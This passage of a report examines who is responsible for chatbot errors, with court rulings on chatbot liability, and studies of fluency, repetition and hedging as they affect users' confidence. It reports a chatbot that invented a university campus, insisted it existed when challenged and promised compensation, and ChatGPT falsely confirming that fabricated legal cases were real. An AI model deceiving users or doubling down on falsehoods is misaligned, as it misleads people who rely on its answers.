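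DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that this ruling and *Moffatt* may be early signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for the chatbots on their own websites. That is possible, but *Moffatt* was decided by a small-claims tribunal, and the Hamm judges allowed a further appeal.

The other German case was about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Two related publishing companies complained that overviews had connected them with other businesses and so linked them to scams and subscription traps. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they answered the search in new wording and made a connection that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied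 that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could check it, and that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

They also noted that the overviews gave no sign of being unreliable, so a clearly labelled answer might conceivably be judged differently. Connor reported for DW that Google said it would appeal. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcomed the ruling as "the accountability we need".

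However, the false statements were about the publishers, who had not relied on them. The ruling makes Google answer to the people its overviews describe, but doesn't decide what Google owes a reader who believes an overview and loses money.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a claim that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge has not decided whether Google is liable. Liability for defamation in the United States usually depends on what the speaker knew or should have known, and an algorithm can't form the necessary intent. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead consider whether the company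 was reckless in building or deploying the model, or failed to correct it after a complaint.

### A promise with nobody behind it

A Chinese user who did rely on a chatbot got a very different result. The man, surnamed Liang, asked an AI app about a university. It invented a campus and insisted that the campus existed when he objected. When he produced evidence, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan.

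The court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Sixth Tone quotes the court's finding that the AI "does not possess civil subject status", so it couldn't bind itself by a promise. The promise didn't bind the developer either, even though it was about as explicit an assurance as a chatbot could give.

The law firm Gowling WLG says that Chinese courts now consider whether the provider was at fault, and that they are strict about illegal content but "pragmatic on accuracy". On this account, a false answer alone does not make the developer liable. A clear warning could therefore help a developer show that it had taken reasonable care. The German judges, by contrast, gave little weight to what users supposedly knew already.

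The difference from *Moffatt* also seems fair on Hawley's account. An airline has a special responsibility for what it tells customers about its own fares, and Moffatt was buying a ticket from it. The developer of Liang's app was not the university and wasn't selling him anything related to the university.

The woman's question about her tablets falls between these cases. The developer doesn't make the tablets, but it may encourage people to ask about their health, and a wrong answer could do far more damage than an invented campus. In one such case, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He is suing in California, where a 2025 law prevents companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that they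 can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable, and argue that the other party was partly at fault.

### People who pass an answer on

Judges have held professionals responsible for chatbots' answers that they used in their own work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama thought that fines weren't deterring such conduct and removed three lawyers from the case.

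In an English case from June 2025, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client, who was suing Qatar National Bank, had done with AI tools. Of the 45 authorities they cited, 18 didn't exist. The High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator because checking the law was his job, not his client's.

The solicitor relied on his client, who relied on the AI tools, but the court was entitled to trust the solicitor. A lawyer who cites a case to a judge vouches that it exists, and so takes on the responsibility that ChatGPT lacks according to the assurance view. He is still responsible even if he explains where he got the citation. These judges were deciding what lawyers owe to courts, so they did not settle whether a developer might also be at fault.

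Outside court, people can choose how much to vouch for. If the woman texts her sister "The chatbot says these two are fine together", she is only reporting an answer, and her sister can decide whether to trust it. If she texts "These two are fine together", her sister can reasonably assume that she knows, and could fairly feel let down to learn that she had only copied the chatbot's reply.

### Evidence before anything goes wrong

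These rulings assigned responsibility for mistakes afterwards, but users have to decide beforehand whether to rely on a chatbot. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask what would justify users' trust. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, use "trust" broadly enough to include trust in the assistant itself, though they accept that it can't truly betray anyone. They think users trust or distrust both the assistant and its developer, and that each needs competence and alignment. The assistant has to be able to do its job, and to do it in line with the user's interests and values. The developer needs the skill to build such an assistant and the motives to do so.

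One of their examples shows why competence isn't enough. A user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. It may book good holidays, and she may never notice anything wrong. Her complaint would be against the developer, as Goldberg would expect, but she would need information from outside the conversation to know she had one.

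Manzini and colleagues propose collecting evidence at three levels.

- **Design:** whether developers have tested the assistant for safety and studied how people use it, including whether its friendly manner leads them to expect too much.
- **Company practice:** whether the developer publishes its commitments and how it handles risks, has an independent internal team test its models, and monitors them after release.
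- **Outside governance:** whether auditors, regulators and other bodies can check the company's claims, hold it to account and give users a way to seek redress.

Each level makes up for weaknesses in the one before. Tests before release can't cover everything users will ask, so the company has to keep watching and correcting the assistant. But the company has commercial reasons to judge itself leniently. Manzini and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal and tobacco companies that misled customers about smoking, and note that a company can gain a good reputation by signing up to commitments and lose little by breaking them. Constitutions and model specifications are therefore useful evidence of what a company intends, but only outside checks can show whether it keeps to them.

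Outside governance also faces what Manzini and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. One company may train a model and another turn it into an assistant. The first can't foresee every use of the model, and the second may not be able to inspect it, so each can plausibly blame the other. The Hamm judges avoided this by making Aesthetify answer to its customers for its contractor's work as well as its own. That is simpler for customers, who know whose website they are on, but it would be harder to apply to an agent that uses several companies' services to complete one task.

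On this account, evidence can largely replace trust in the developer. If independent testers had published the chatbot's error rate on questions about doses, the woman could count less on the developer's good intentions. She would still be trusting the testers and would not know whether the answer about her own tablets was right, but she could better estimate the chance that it was wrong. Manzini and colleagues add that companies often write such documents for regulators and specialists, so someone also has to explain them to the chatbot's users.

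## Confidence: feeling sure that an answer is right

*Confidence* here means feeling sure that a particular answer is right. The woman with the cold felt sure of the reply she read and went to bed without looking for published error rates, which might have helped her. She could have felt sure without relying on the answer, for example if she had asked out of curiosity and had no tablets in the house. She could also have felt sure without trusting anyone, as people do when they accept a sum on a calculator and would hold nobody responsible if it were wrong.

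*Metacognition* (Schwarz, 2013), a review of research on how people judge their own thinking, distinguishes two ways confidence can go wrong. Suppose someone is right 10% of the time on one task and 30% on another, but believes she is right 60% and 80% of the time. She is very poorly *calibrated*, because her confidence is far from matching how often she is right. But her confidence still *discriminates* between the tasks, because she is surer about the one she does better. For a chatbot user, discrimination may be more useful than calibration. If she is less sure of the wrong answers than of the right ones, she knows which to check first, even if she is too sure of them all.

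### From ease to a feeling of truth

People can judge whether a claim is true by comparing it with what they already know or by looking for evidence. Both take effort, so they often go by how the claim feels. Psychologists call the ease of reading and understanding a text its *fluency*, and Schwarz describes how this ease can make a claim feel true.

A text may be easy to read because the print is clear, the words are common, the argument is coherent or the reader has seen it before. Readers notice the ease but usually not its cause. They accept the first plausible explanation that comes to mind, which tends to come from the task they are doing. If they are asked whether they have seen a statement before, they take its ease as a sign that they have, but if they are asked whether it is true, they take the same ease as a sign of truth.

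It is often sensible to treat ease as a sign that a claim is true. According to Schwarz, people judge a claim by whether others believe it and whether it has evidence behind it, fits their other beliefs, is coherent and comes from a credible source. Claims that meet these criteria are often easier to take in. A widely held view is familiar, for instance, and a coherent story is easier to follow. But things unrelated to truth, such as repetition, can also make a claim easy to take in. In one experiment Schwarz reports, hearing one person state an opinion three times made it seem almost as widely shared as hearing it from three people.

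The reply the woman received was easy in several of these ways. It used short, common words, answered the question she had asked, and fitted what many people assume about medicines sold without a prescription. None of this was evidence of whether both products contained paracetamol.

How easy a text is to read also affects how closely people check it. If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. When Song and Schwarz printed the question in a font that was hard to read, twice as many readers noticed the mistake. However, the font made people more doubtful in general, so they did worse on questions where the first answer that came to mind was correct.

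The effect disappears when people see where the feeling comes from. Readers who realise that a text is hard to read because of its font stop holding the difficulty against its content. In principle, a chatbot user could discount the smoothness of an answer by remembering that these systems write smoothly about everything, but she would have to remember it while reading.

### Repetition, colour and wording

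The evidence is strongest for the effect of repetition. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino gave people 60 plausible but obscure claims and asked how sure they were that each was true or false. Participants did this three times, two weeks apart, with some of the claims repeated each time. They became surer that the repeated claims were true, both for true claims and for false ones, while their ratings of the other claims didn't change.

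Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies of this kind with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. After they corrected for this, people still rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The effect is small, but it persists when researchers pay people to be accurate, and even when people know enough to see that a statement is false. It doesn't appear reliably for extremely implausible claims.

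A chatbot's reply might state its conclusion at the start and again at the end, and a nervous user might ask the same question three times and get the same answer in different words. This repetition could make her more confident in the answer, although it all came from one source.

However, repetition might make a statement seem true for some reason other than ease. Ye and colleagues describe a rival theory, in which repeating a statement strengthens the links between its concepts in memory, and people judge it true because those links form a coherent whole. To test ease separately, researchers have to make a statement easier to read without repeating it.

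In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were printed in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants judged the easier-to-read statements true more often than chance and the harder-to-read ones true at chance level. The design is neat because a statement's colour is not evidence of its truth, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

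In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tested whether colour contrast affects how true a statement seems. They ran two online experiments based on a previous study, in which the contrast sometimes changed unexpectedly. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the text was easier to read, but neither the contrast nor the unexpected changes affected how true the statements seemed. After combining their results with those of published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

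A similar thing happened with wording, which is closer to what chatbots vary. In a 2010 experiment with 46 people, participants were more inclined to believe statements that were worded more concretely, with an effect of 0.48 standard deviations. For example, they were more inclined to believe that C. Dickens "wrote" the play *Miss Sara Sampson* than that the play "is by" him. (Gotthold Ephraim Lessing wrote it.) *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated the experiment with 246 people on paper and 220 online, and found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero. Concreteness isn't quite the same as fluency, but the result is a reason to be cautious about claims that small changes of style have large effects on belief.

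There is good evidence that repetition makes claims feel truer, but much weaker evidence that ease of reading does so when a claim is read only once. Chatbot users mostly read an answer once. The experiments also used isolated trivia sentences, whereas chatbots usually explain their answers, so readers can judge them by more than how easy they are to read.

Schwarz also argues that ease has more influence when it changes, so the effect is larger in experiments where each person sees both easy and difficult statements. Someone who reads only polished chatbot answers all day may therefore get little extra confidence from the polish of any one of them. The effect should be stronger for someone who reads a chatbot's tidy summary just after giving up on a badly written forum thread.

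### When polish costs nothing

Readers may also believe a polished answer because they take the polish as evidence about the writer. Many people think this inference is misleading when the writer is a chatbot.

1. A polished explanation costs a human writer effort, and it is easier to write for someone who knows the subject. Polish is therefore some evidence of care and knowledge.
2. A language model produces equally polished text, at the same low cost, whether or not the content is right.
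3. So the polish of a chatbot's answer is little or no evidence that the answer is right.
4. Readers go on treating it as evidence, and so feel surer than they should.

Fluency is plausibly a sign of knowledge in people, but its reliability is easy to overstate. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) say in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that fluency between people is a reliable guide because it usually goes with familiarity, honesty and skill in communicating. But an advertising agency can polish a claim it knows nothing about, and an engineer who knows a great deal about bridges may explain them awkwardly when writing in her third language.

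The argument needs only a modest difference, though. Suppose a forum has 100 answers, half of them right, and 30 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones are well written. A well-written answer then has a 75% chance of being right (30 out of 40), and a badly written one has a 33% chance (20 out of 60). Suppose also that a chatbot is right 95% of the time and writes 98% of its answers well, whether they are right or wrong. A well-written answer from the chatbot has a 95% chance of being right, which is what the reader would have thought before looking at the style.

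In *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) support the second step by arguing that models express recalled facts, inferences and guesses equally fluently. They admit that the evidence about models is weaker than the evidence about people. The painkiller tests by Kousar and colleagues also support this step, since the models' confidence ratings were only modestly lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

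However, "modestly lower" still means there is a difference. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that a model's internal activity may differ when it is guessing, and that its answers may vary more when it is asked the same question several times. Developers could try to train models to put these signs into words. A reply such as "I don't know whether your cold remedy contains paracetamol, so check the packet" is as polished as the one the woman got, and far more useful. The second step therefore seems right about polish but may not hold for expressed certainty, which can be informative if developers make it so. A lack of polish can also be informative. If a chatbot contradicts itself within a reply, at least one of the two statements is wrong.

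An objection to the third step is that better models tend to be both clearer and more accurate, so clarity should still be evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a reader sees equal numbers of answers from two models, without knowing which model wrote which. The older model is clear half the time and right 60% of the time, the newer one is clear 95% of the time and right 95% of the time, and neither is any clearer when it is right than when it is wrong. For this reader, a clear answer has an 83% chance of being right and an unclear one has a 63% chance.

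So the objection is correct about that reader, but clarity helps her only because it suggests which model wrote the answer. Once she knows the newer model wrote it, the chance that it is right is 95%, whether or not it is clear. Most people know which chatbot they are using and need to judge whether this particular answer is wrong. Clarity can't help them do that unless the model writes less clearly when it is wrong.

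Clear writing does make an answer easier to check. The woman could compare "two 500 mg tablets, then nothing for four hours" with the packet, which she couldn't do with a vague paragraph about sensible use. But this only helps if she looks at the packet, and the Moses question suggests that people examine a text less closely when it is easy to read.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, because a worthless cue need not make anyone too sure. If a user judged the chatbot in the example by the standards of the forum, a well-written answer would leave her 75% sure when she ought to be 95% sure. Her problem would be poor discrimination: she would feel about equally sure of right and wrong answers, so she wouldn't know which one in twenty to check. Whether people are also too sure overall depends on how accurate the chatbot is and how much its style impresses them. Only experiments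 with chatbot answers can show how much the style impresses them.

Readers might also unlearn the habit of treating fluency as a sign of truth. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), the psychologist Christian Unkelbach proposed that people use fluency this way because experience has taught them that it tends to go with truth. After a learning phase in which fluent statements tended to be false, his participants judged fluent statements less likely to be true. In a further experiment, people who had learned from coloured text that easy-to-read statements tended to be false also judged repeated statements less likely to be true.

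But the lesson would be harder to learn from a chatbot. Unkelbach's participants saw a clearly reversed correlation, whereas how polished a chatbot's answer sounds may have almost no correlation with whether it is true, which is harder to notice. Users also seldom find out which answers were wrong. If the woman wakes up feeling fine, she will probably count the reply as a success, even though she may have gone over the limit.

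### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider *Epistemia*, a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, a deeper problem than misplaced confidence. The user gets "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". A search engine used to return a list of documents for people to compare, but a chatbot returns one finished answer, so comparing sources becomes optional.

They distinguish Epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to put too much faith in automated advice, and argue that Epistemia doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong. Even if the reply the woman received had been correct, she would have gone to bed sure of something she hadn't assessed.

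They trace Epistemia to the way models work. They divide human judgment into seven stages, compare each with what they take to be its counterpart in a language model, and find a "fault line" in every pair. For example, people start from what they perceive and the company they are in, whereas a model starts from text. They also argue that a model always has to produce an output, while people can notice that they don't know something and suspend judgment. They expect Epistemia to get worse as models improve, because answers will become more persuasive but models won't gain any ability to evaluate them.

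Some of these claims are too strong. A model that has to produce an output can still produce "I can't tell from what you've told me". The claim that models do no genuine reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the new proofs that Lean has checked. But Epistemia, as they define it, is mainly a condition of the reader, and it could arise whatever happens inside the model. A student who copies the conclusion of a textbook chapter she didn't understand is in much the same position, even though the textbook's author understood it.

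The comparison with textbooks also raises the question of what harm Epistemia does when the answers are accurate. People accept most of what doctors and encyclopedias tell them without evaluating it, which saves a lot of time when the source is good. But someone who never evaluates answers seems to face two problems: she won't notice when a usually good source answers a question it isn't reliable on, and she can't explain or defend what she believes. The second problem hardly matters to a woman with a headache, but it matters a great deal to a student, or to a judge who has to give reasons for a decision.

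Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think it rests on a bad comparison. They say Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a human being who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a bare model, without the search tools, interface, users and organisations that surround it in practice. Much of the contrast therefore comes from how the comparison was set up.

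Cabitza and Colombo also think the comparison is too flattering to humans. People often mistake correlations for causes and express more certainty than they should. When human knowledge is reliable, it is often because written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch mistakes. They add that instruments can contribute to knowledge without having human abilities. A telescope doesn't see as an astronomer does, and a database has no memories, but both are useful within a practice that checks results and makes somebody responsible for them.

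They illustrate this with two clinicians who use the same model. One asks it questions directly. The other uses it through a system that finds the relevant passages of an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. She must verify and countersign each statement before it goes into a patient's record. The model may generate text in the same way for both, but only the second clinician can see where a claim came from and is clearly responsible for accepting it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard additions such as document retrieval as partial remedies, which may even worsen Epistemia by giving the answers more authority.

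Cabitza and Colombo seem right that we should judge the whole arrangement, because the model alone doesn't explain why the second clinician is better placed. But her advantage depends on her actually reading the passages. If she is forty patients behind and countersigns everything, the guideline extracts will make the answers look better supported even though nobody has evaluated them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear this outcome, but neither paper measures how often it happens. Like the first clinician, the woman with the cold has no guideline on the screen and nobody asking her to sign.

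### Luhmann's confidence

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) uses "confidence" in a different sense, to mean expecting something without considering alternatives. People go for a Sunday walk without wondering whether a car will leave the road and hit them. They have to ignore most such possibilities, because they would otherwise live in permanent uncertainty. Trust, for Luhmann, involves choosing to take a risk. Someone who buys a used car or leaves a babysitter alone with the children could have decided not to, and knows that it may go badly. He adds that trust requires the possible damage to be greater than the benefit, since otherwise the choice would be a simple calculation.

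Luhmann's trust and confidence are both forms of reliance as this report uses the term. His confidence is closer to the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen calls trust than to feeling sure of a particular answer, because someone can have it without ever having asked whether the answer is right.

Luhmann distinguishes confidence from trust partly by how people react to disappointment. People whose confidence is disappointed attribute the failure to something outside themselves, while people whose trust is disappointed have to consider their own part in it and may regret their choice. Baier's account differs in that people whose trust is disappointed may blame whoever let them down. The two reactions are compatible, since parents who come home to find the babysitter gone could easily regret their choice and blame the babysitter. But the accounts classify other cases differently. A man who knowingly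 takes a chance on a car at an anonymous auction trusts in Luhmann's sense but merely relies in Baier's. Conversely, Luhmann's first example of confidence is the expectation that politicians will try to avoid war. Citizens would surely blame politicians who started one, even though the citizens had never chosen to run the risk.

The woman's question about her tablets looks more like what Luhmann calls trust. She could have read the packet, and she risked serious harm to relieve one night's headache. If she had learned of the mistake the next morning, she might naturally have thought, "I should have checked." The office worker who pasted a chatbot's summary into his email is a better example of what Luhmann calls confidence, since he never thought to open the thread. If the summary had left something out, he would probably say that the chatbot had missed it.

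Frequent use alone doesn't amount to confidence in Luhmann's sense, because he allows that trust can be routine too. The difference is whether the user still sees an alternative. Confidence can become trust when people find that they could avoid relying on something, and trust can revert to confidence when they stop believing that their choice makes a difference. Many people presumably started using chatbots as an experiment, alongside a search engine, and later stopped opening the search engine. Others never made a choice, because a search engine began to put a generated summary above its results or an employer replaced the help desk with a chatbot. Habitual use of both kinds seems closer to Luhmann's confidence, at least for small tasks. The same users may well think about who else to ask if they find a lump or face a lawsuit.

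The reminder to check important information can also be understood this way. It makes users aware of an alternative, and so turns an unconsidered expectation back into a choice. Luhmann saw a similar attempt in political and economic liberalism, which made individuals responsible for deciding whom to trust. A user who ignores the reminder and gets a wrong answer is more likely to blame herself, which benefits the company.

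## How wording and length change people's confidence in chatbot answers

Researchers have shown people the same chatbot answers in different wording or at different lengths to test how style affects their confidence. Most of these experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, which made more mistakes than current ones. Their error rates are therefore out of date, but readers' habits may have changed less.

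### Two gaps between people and models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

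*Calibration error* measures how far confidence is from accuracy. If someone feels 90% sure of each of 100 answers and 70 are right, their calibration error is 20 percentage points. If they feel 60% sure of each of another 100 answers and 70 of those are right, their error on these is 10 points and their overall error is the average, 15. Overconfidence and underconfidence both count as errors, so they don't cancel out. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

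Steyvers and colleagues also measured discrimination, or how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error doesn't capture this, because someone who says "70%" every time about a chatbot that is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero but no discrimination. The discrimination score is how often the right answer received the higher confidence when every right answer was compared with every wrong one. Guessing would score about 50%, and perfect discrimination 100%. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the model's score and people's.

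| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 78% | 59% |

Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted a fairly even spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than usual. The small GPT-4o model was right on 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions, but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew its usual record and said "85%" every time would have appeared overconfident by 22 percentage points. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full set and the questions selected from it.

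The discrimination gap, which was between 14 and 19 points for all three models, is the more worrying result. It doesn't depend on how accurate people expected the model to be overall. People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and those who thought they knew a subject well were hardly better at it.

### Longer explanations

Of the 301 participants, 179 read explanations that the models had written at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones had a median of 34. The shortest version was a single sentence with no reasons, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

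People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long, even though the answer, and so its accuracy, was the same in every version. The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People were more confident in the right answer in 54% of comparisons when explanations were long and in 57% when there were none, and the data were more consistent with no real difference than with a real one.

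Steyvers and colleagues think people were reading shallowly and treating length as a sign of accuracy. That is plausible, but a longer explanation also contains more reasons. A reader who can't assess those reasons might sensibly suppose that having more of them makes the answer more likely to be right, as is often true when a person wrote it. As with polish, the problem is that a model can write 115 words in support of a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

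Longer answers aren't always more persuasive, either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of an assistant's answers predicted how much it persuaded users. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Neither study varied length on its own, and the tutor may have written more to students who were already confused. But both studies involved real conversations, whereas participants in the earlier experiment read a single explanation and couldn't ask questions.

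### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the same experiment, people were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". Matching the wording to the model's own confidence might therefore narrow both gaps.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a chatbot by keeping only the existing ratings where the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence. For example, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations where GPT-3.5 had given its answer a probability of 65% or less. Among the ratings they kept, people's calibration error was 15.0 points for GPT-3.5, 22.5 for PaLM 2 and 11.1 for GPT-4o. Discrimination rose to between 65% and 69%.

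The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates these figures. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result with the usual wording. The hedged explanations also differed in content, because the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to explain why it was not sure. It gave false reasons, suggesting in one case that two carts stuck together might move in different directions. Readers may have lost confidence because of the bad physics rather than the hedging. A further experiment with 81 people largely rules this out, because the models only rewrote the usual explanations in a more or less certain tone, and the improvement was about as large.

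Participants made better judgements about the model when its wording matched its confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who learn that an answer is doubtful still need somewhere to find a better one. The woman with the cold had a packet to read, so "I'm not sure" could have helped her more than it helped the participants.

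Matching a chatbot's wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is informative, and research from 2026 is mixed on whether it is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is wrong 25% of the time but has a well-calibrated confidence signal. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard over half of its right answers. If it hedged those doubtful answers instead, it would put "I'm not sure" in front of over half of its right answers.

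The confidence models state in their replies is often less informative than their internal probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that internal probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, followed by hedges in words and then stated percentages. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assigned more confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it, and that this worsened their calibration.

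*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, but models differ a good deal. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, where lower is better. Flash-Lite also did worse than models from the previous generation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that, for five of six leading models, stated confidence was no useful guide to whether an answer was right. It tested only one narrow task, so it doesn't show that their confidence is uninformative in general.

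*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of misplaced hedges. When the researchers put hedges exactly on the system's wrong turns in a shared task, people accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%, and they accepted the correct turns about as often as before. In a second version, the hedges followed the system's own uncertainty, and 69% of them fell on real errors. People accepted 41% of those errors instead of 57%, but they also accepted only 49% of the correct turns that the system hedged by mistake, down from 87%. The changes in the second version were not statistically significant, so the figures are rough.

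### "I'm not sure, but..."

The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues mainly measured what people believed. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) also measured what people did when they could look things up. In the experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth worked without AI. The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong.

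One AI group saw the answers without hedges. In another, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
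| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | not asked |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |

When the AI hedged in the first person, people were less confident in its answers, relied on them less (as measured by how often they agreed) and were right more often. They also became less willing to use the system, but their trust in the broad engineering sense, meaning their beliefs about its ability and integrity, hardly changed.

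People who saw unhedged AI answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 74% for those who worked without AI, yet both groups were about equally confident in their final answers. A more accurate search engine would presumably have raised accuracy instead of lowering it.

Kim and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. The two groups that saw hedges differed reliably only in how much they wanted to use the system. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%).

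The benefit of the hedges also depended on how often the AI was wrong. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right. If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, hedging at random would lower their accuracy from about 92% to 81%. By the same calculation, first-person hedges would lower it only from about 90% to 87%, which gives some support for preferring them. These breakdowns come from an exploratory analysis, so they are a reason to be cautious about indiscriminate hedging but not a reliable forecast of its effects.

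People still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers. Bare phrases of doubt or confidence had a much larger effect in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier trivia experiment that didn't use answers from a real model. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it came with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% of the time with "I'm completely sure it's". The tasks differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is that people give more weight to a detailed paragraph with links to sources than to the doubtful words in front of it.

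Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers by GPT-5 mini and give the lowest and highest confidence that the wording suggested. In English, the average range was 39% to 61%. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than most others for the least certain wording, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures for the most certain. Only seven to ten readers in each language gave usable responses, and differences in the model's phrases between languages may explain some of the variation.

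People also interpret confidence percentages in different ways. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people took a chatbot's stated confidence to mean the chance that the reply was right. Others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the explanations and source links that chatbots often add to their answers. In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States answered eight yes-or-no trivia questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Its explanations came from ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, and its links came from the search tool Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

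| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was right (1 to 7) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
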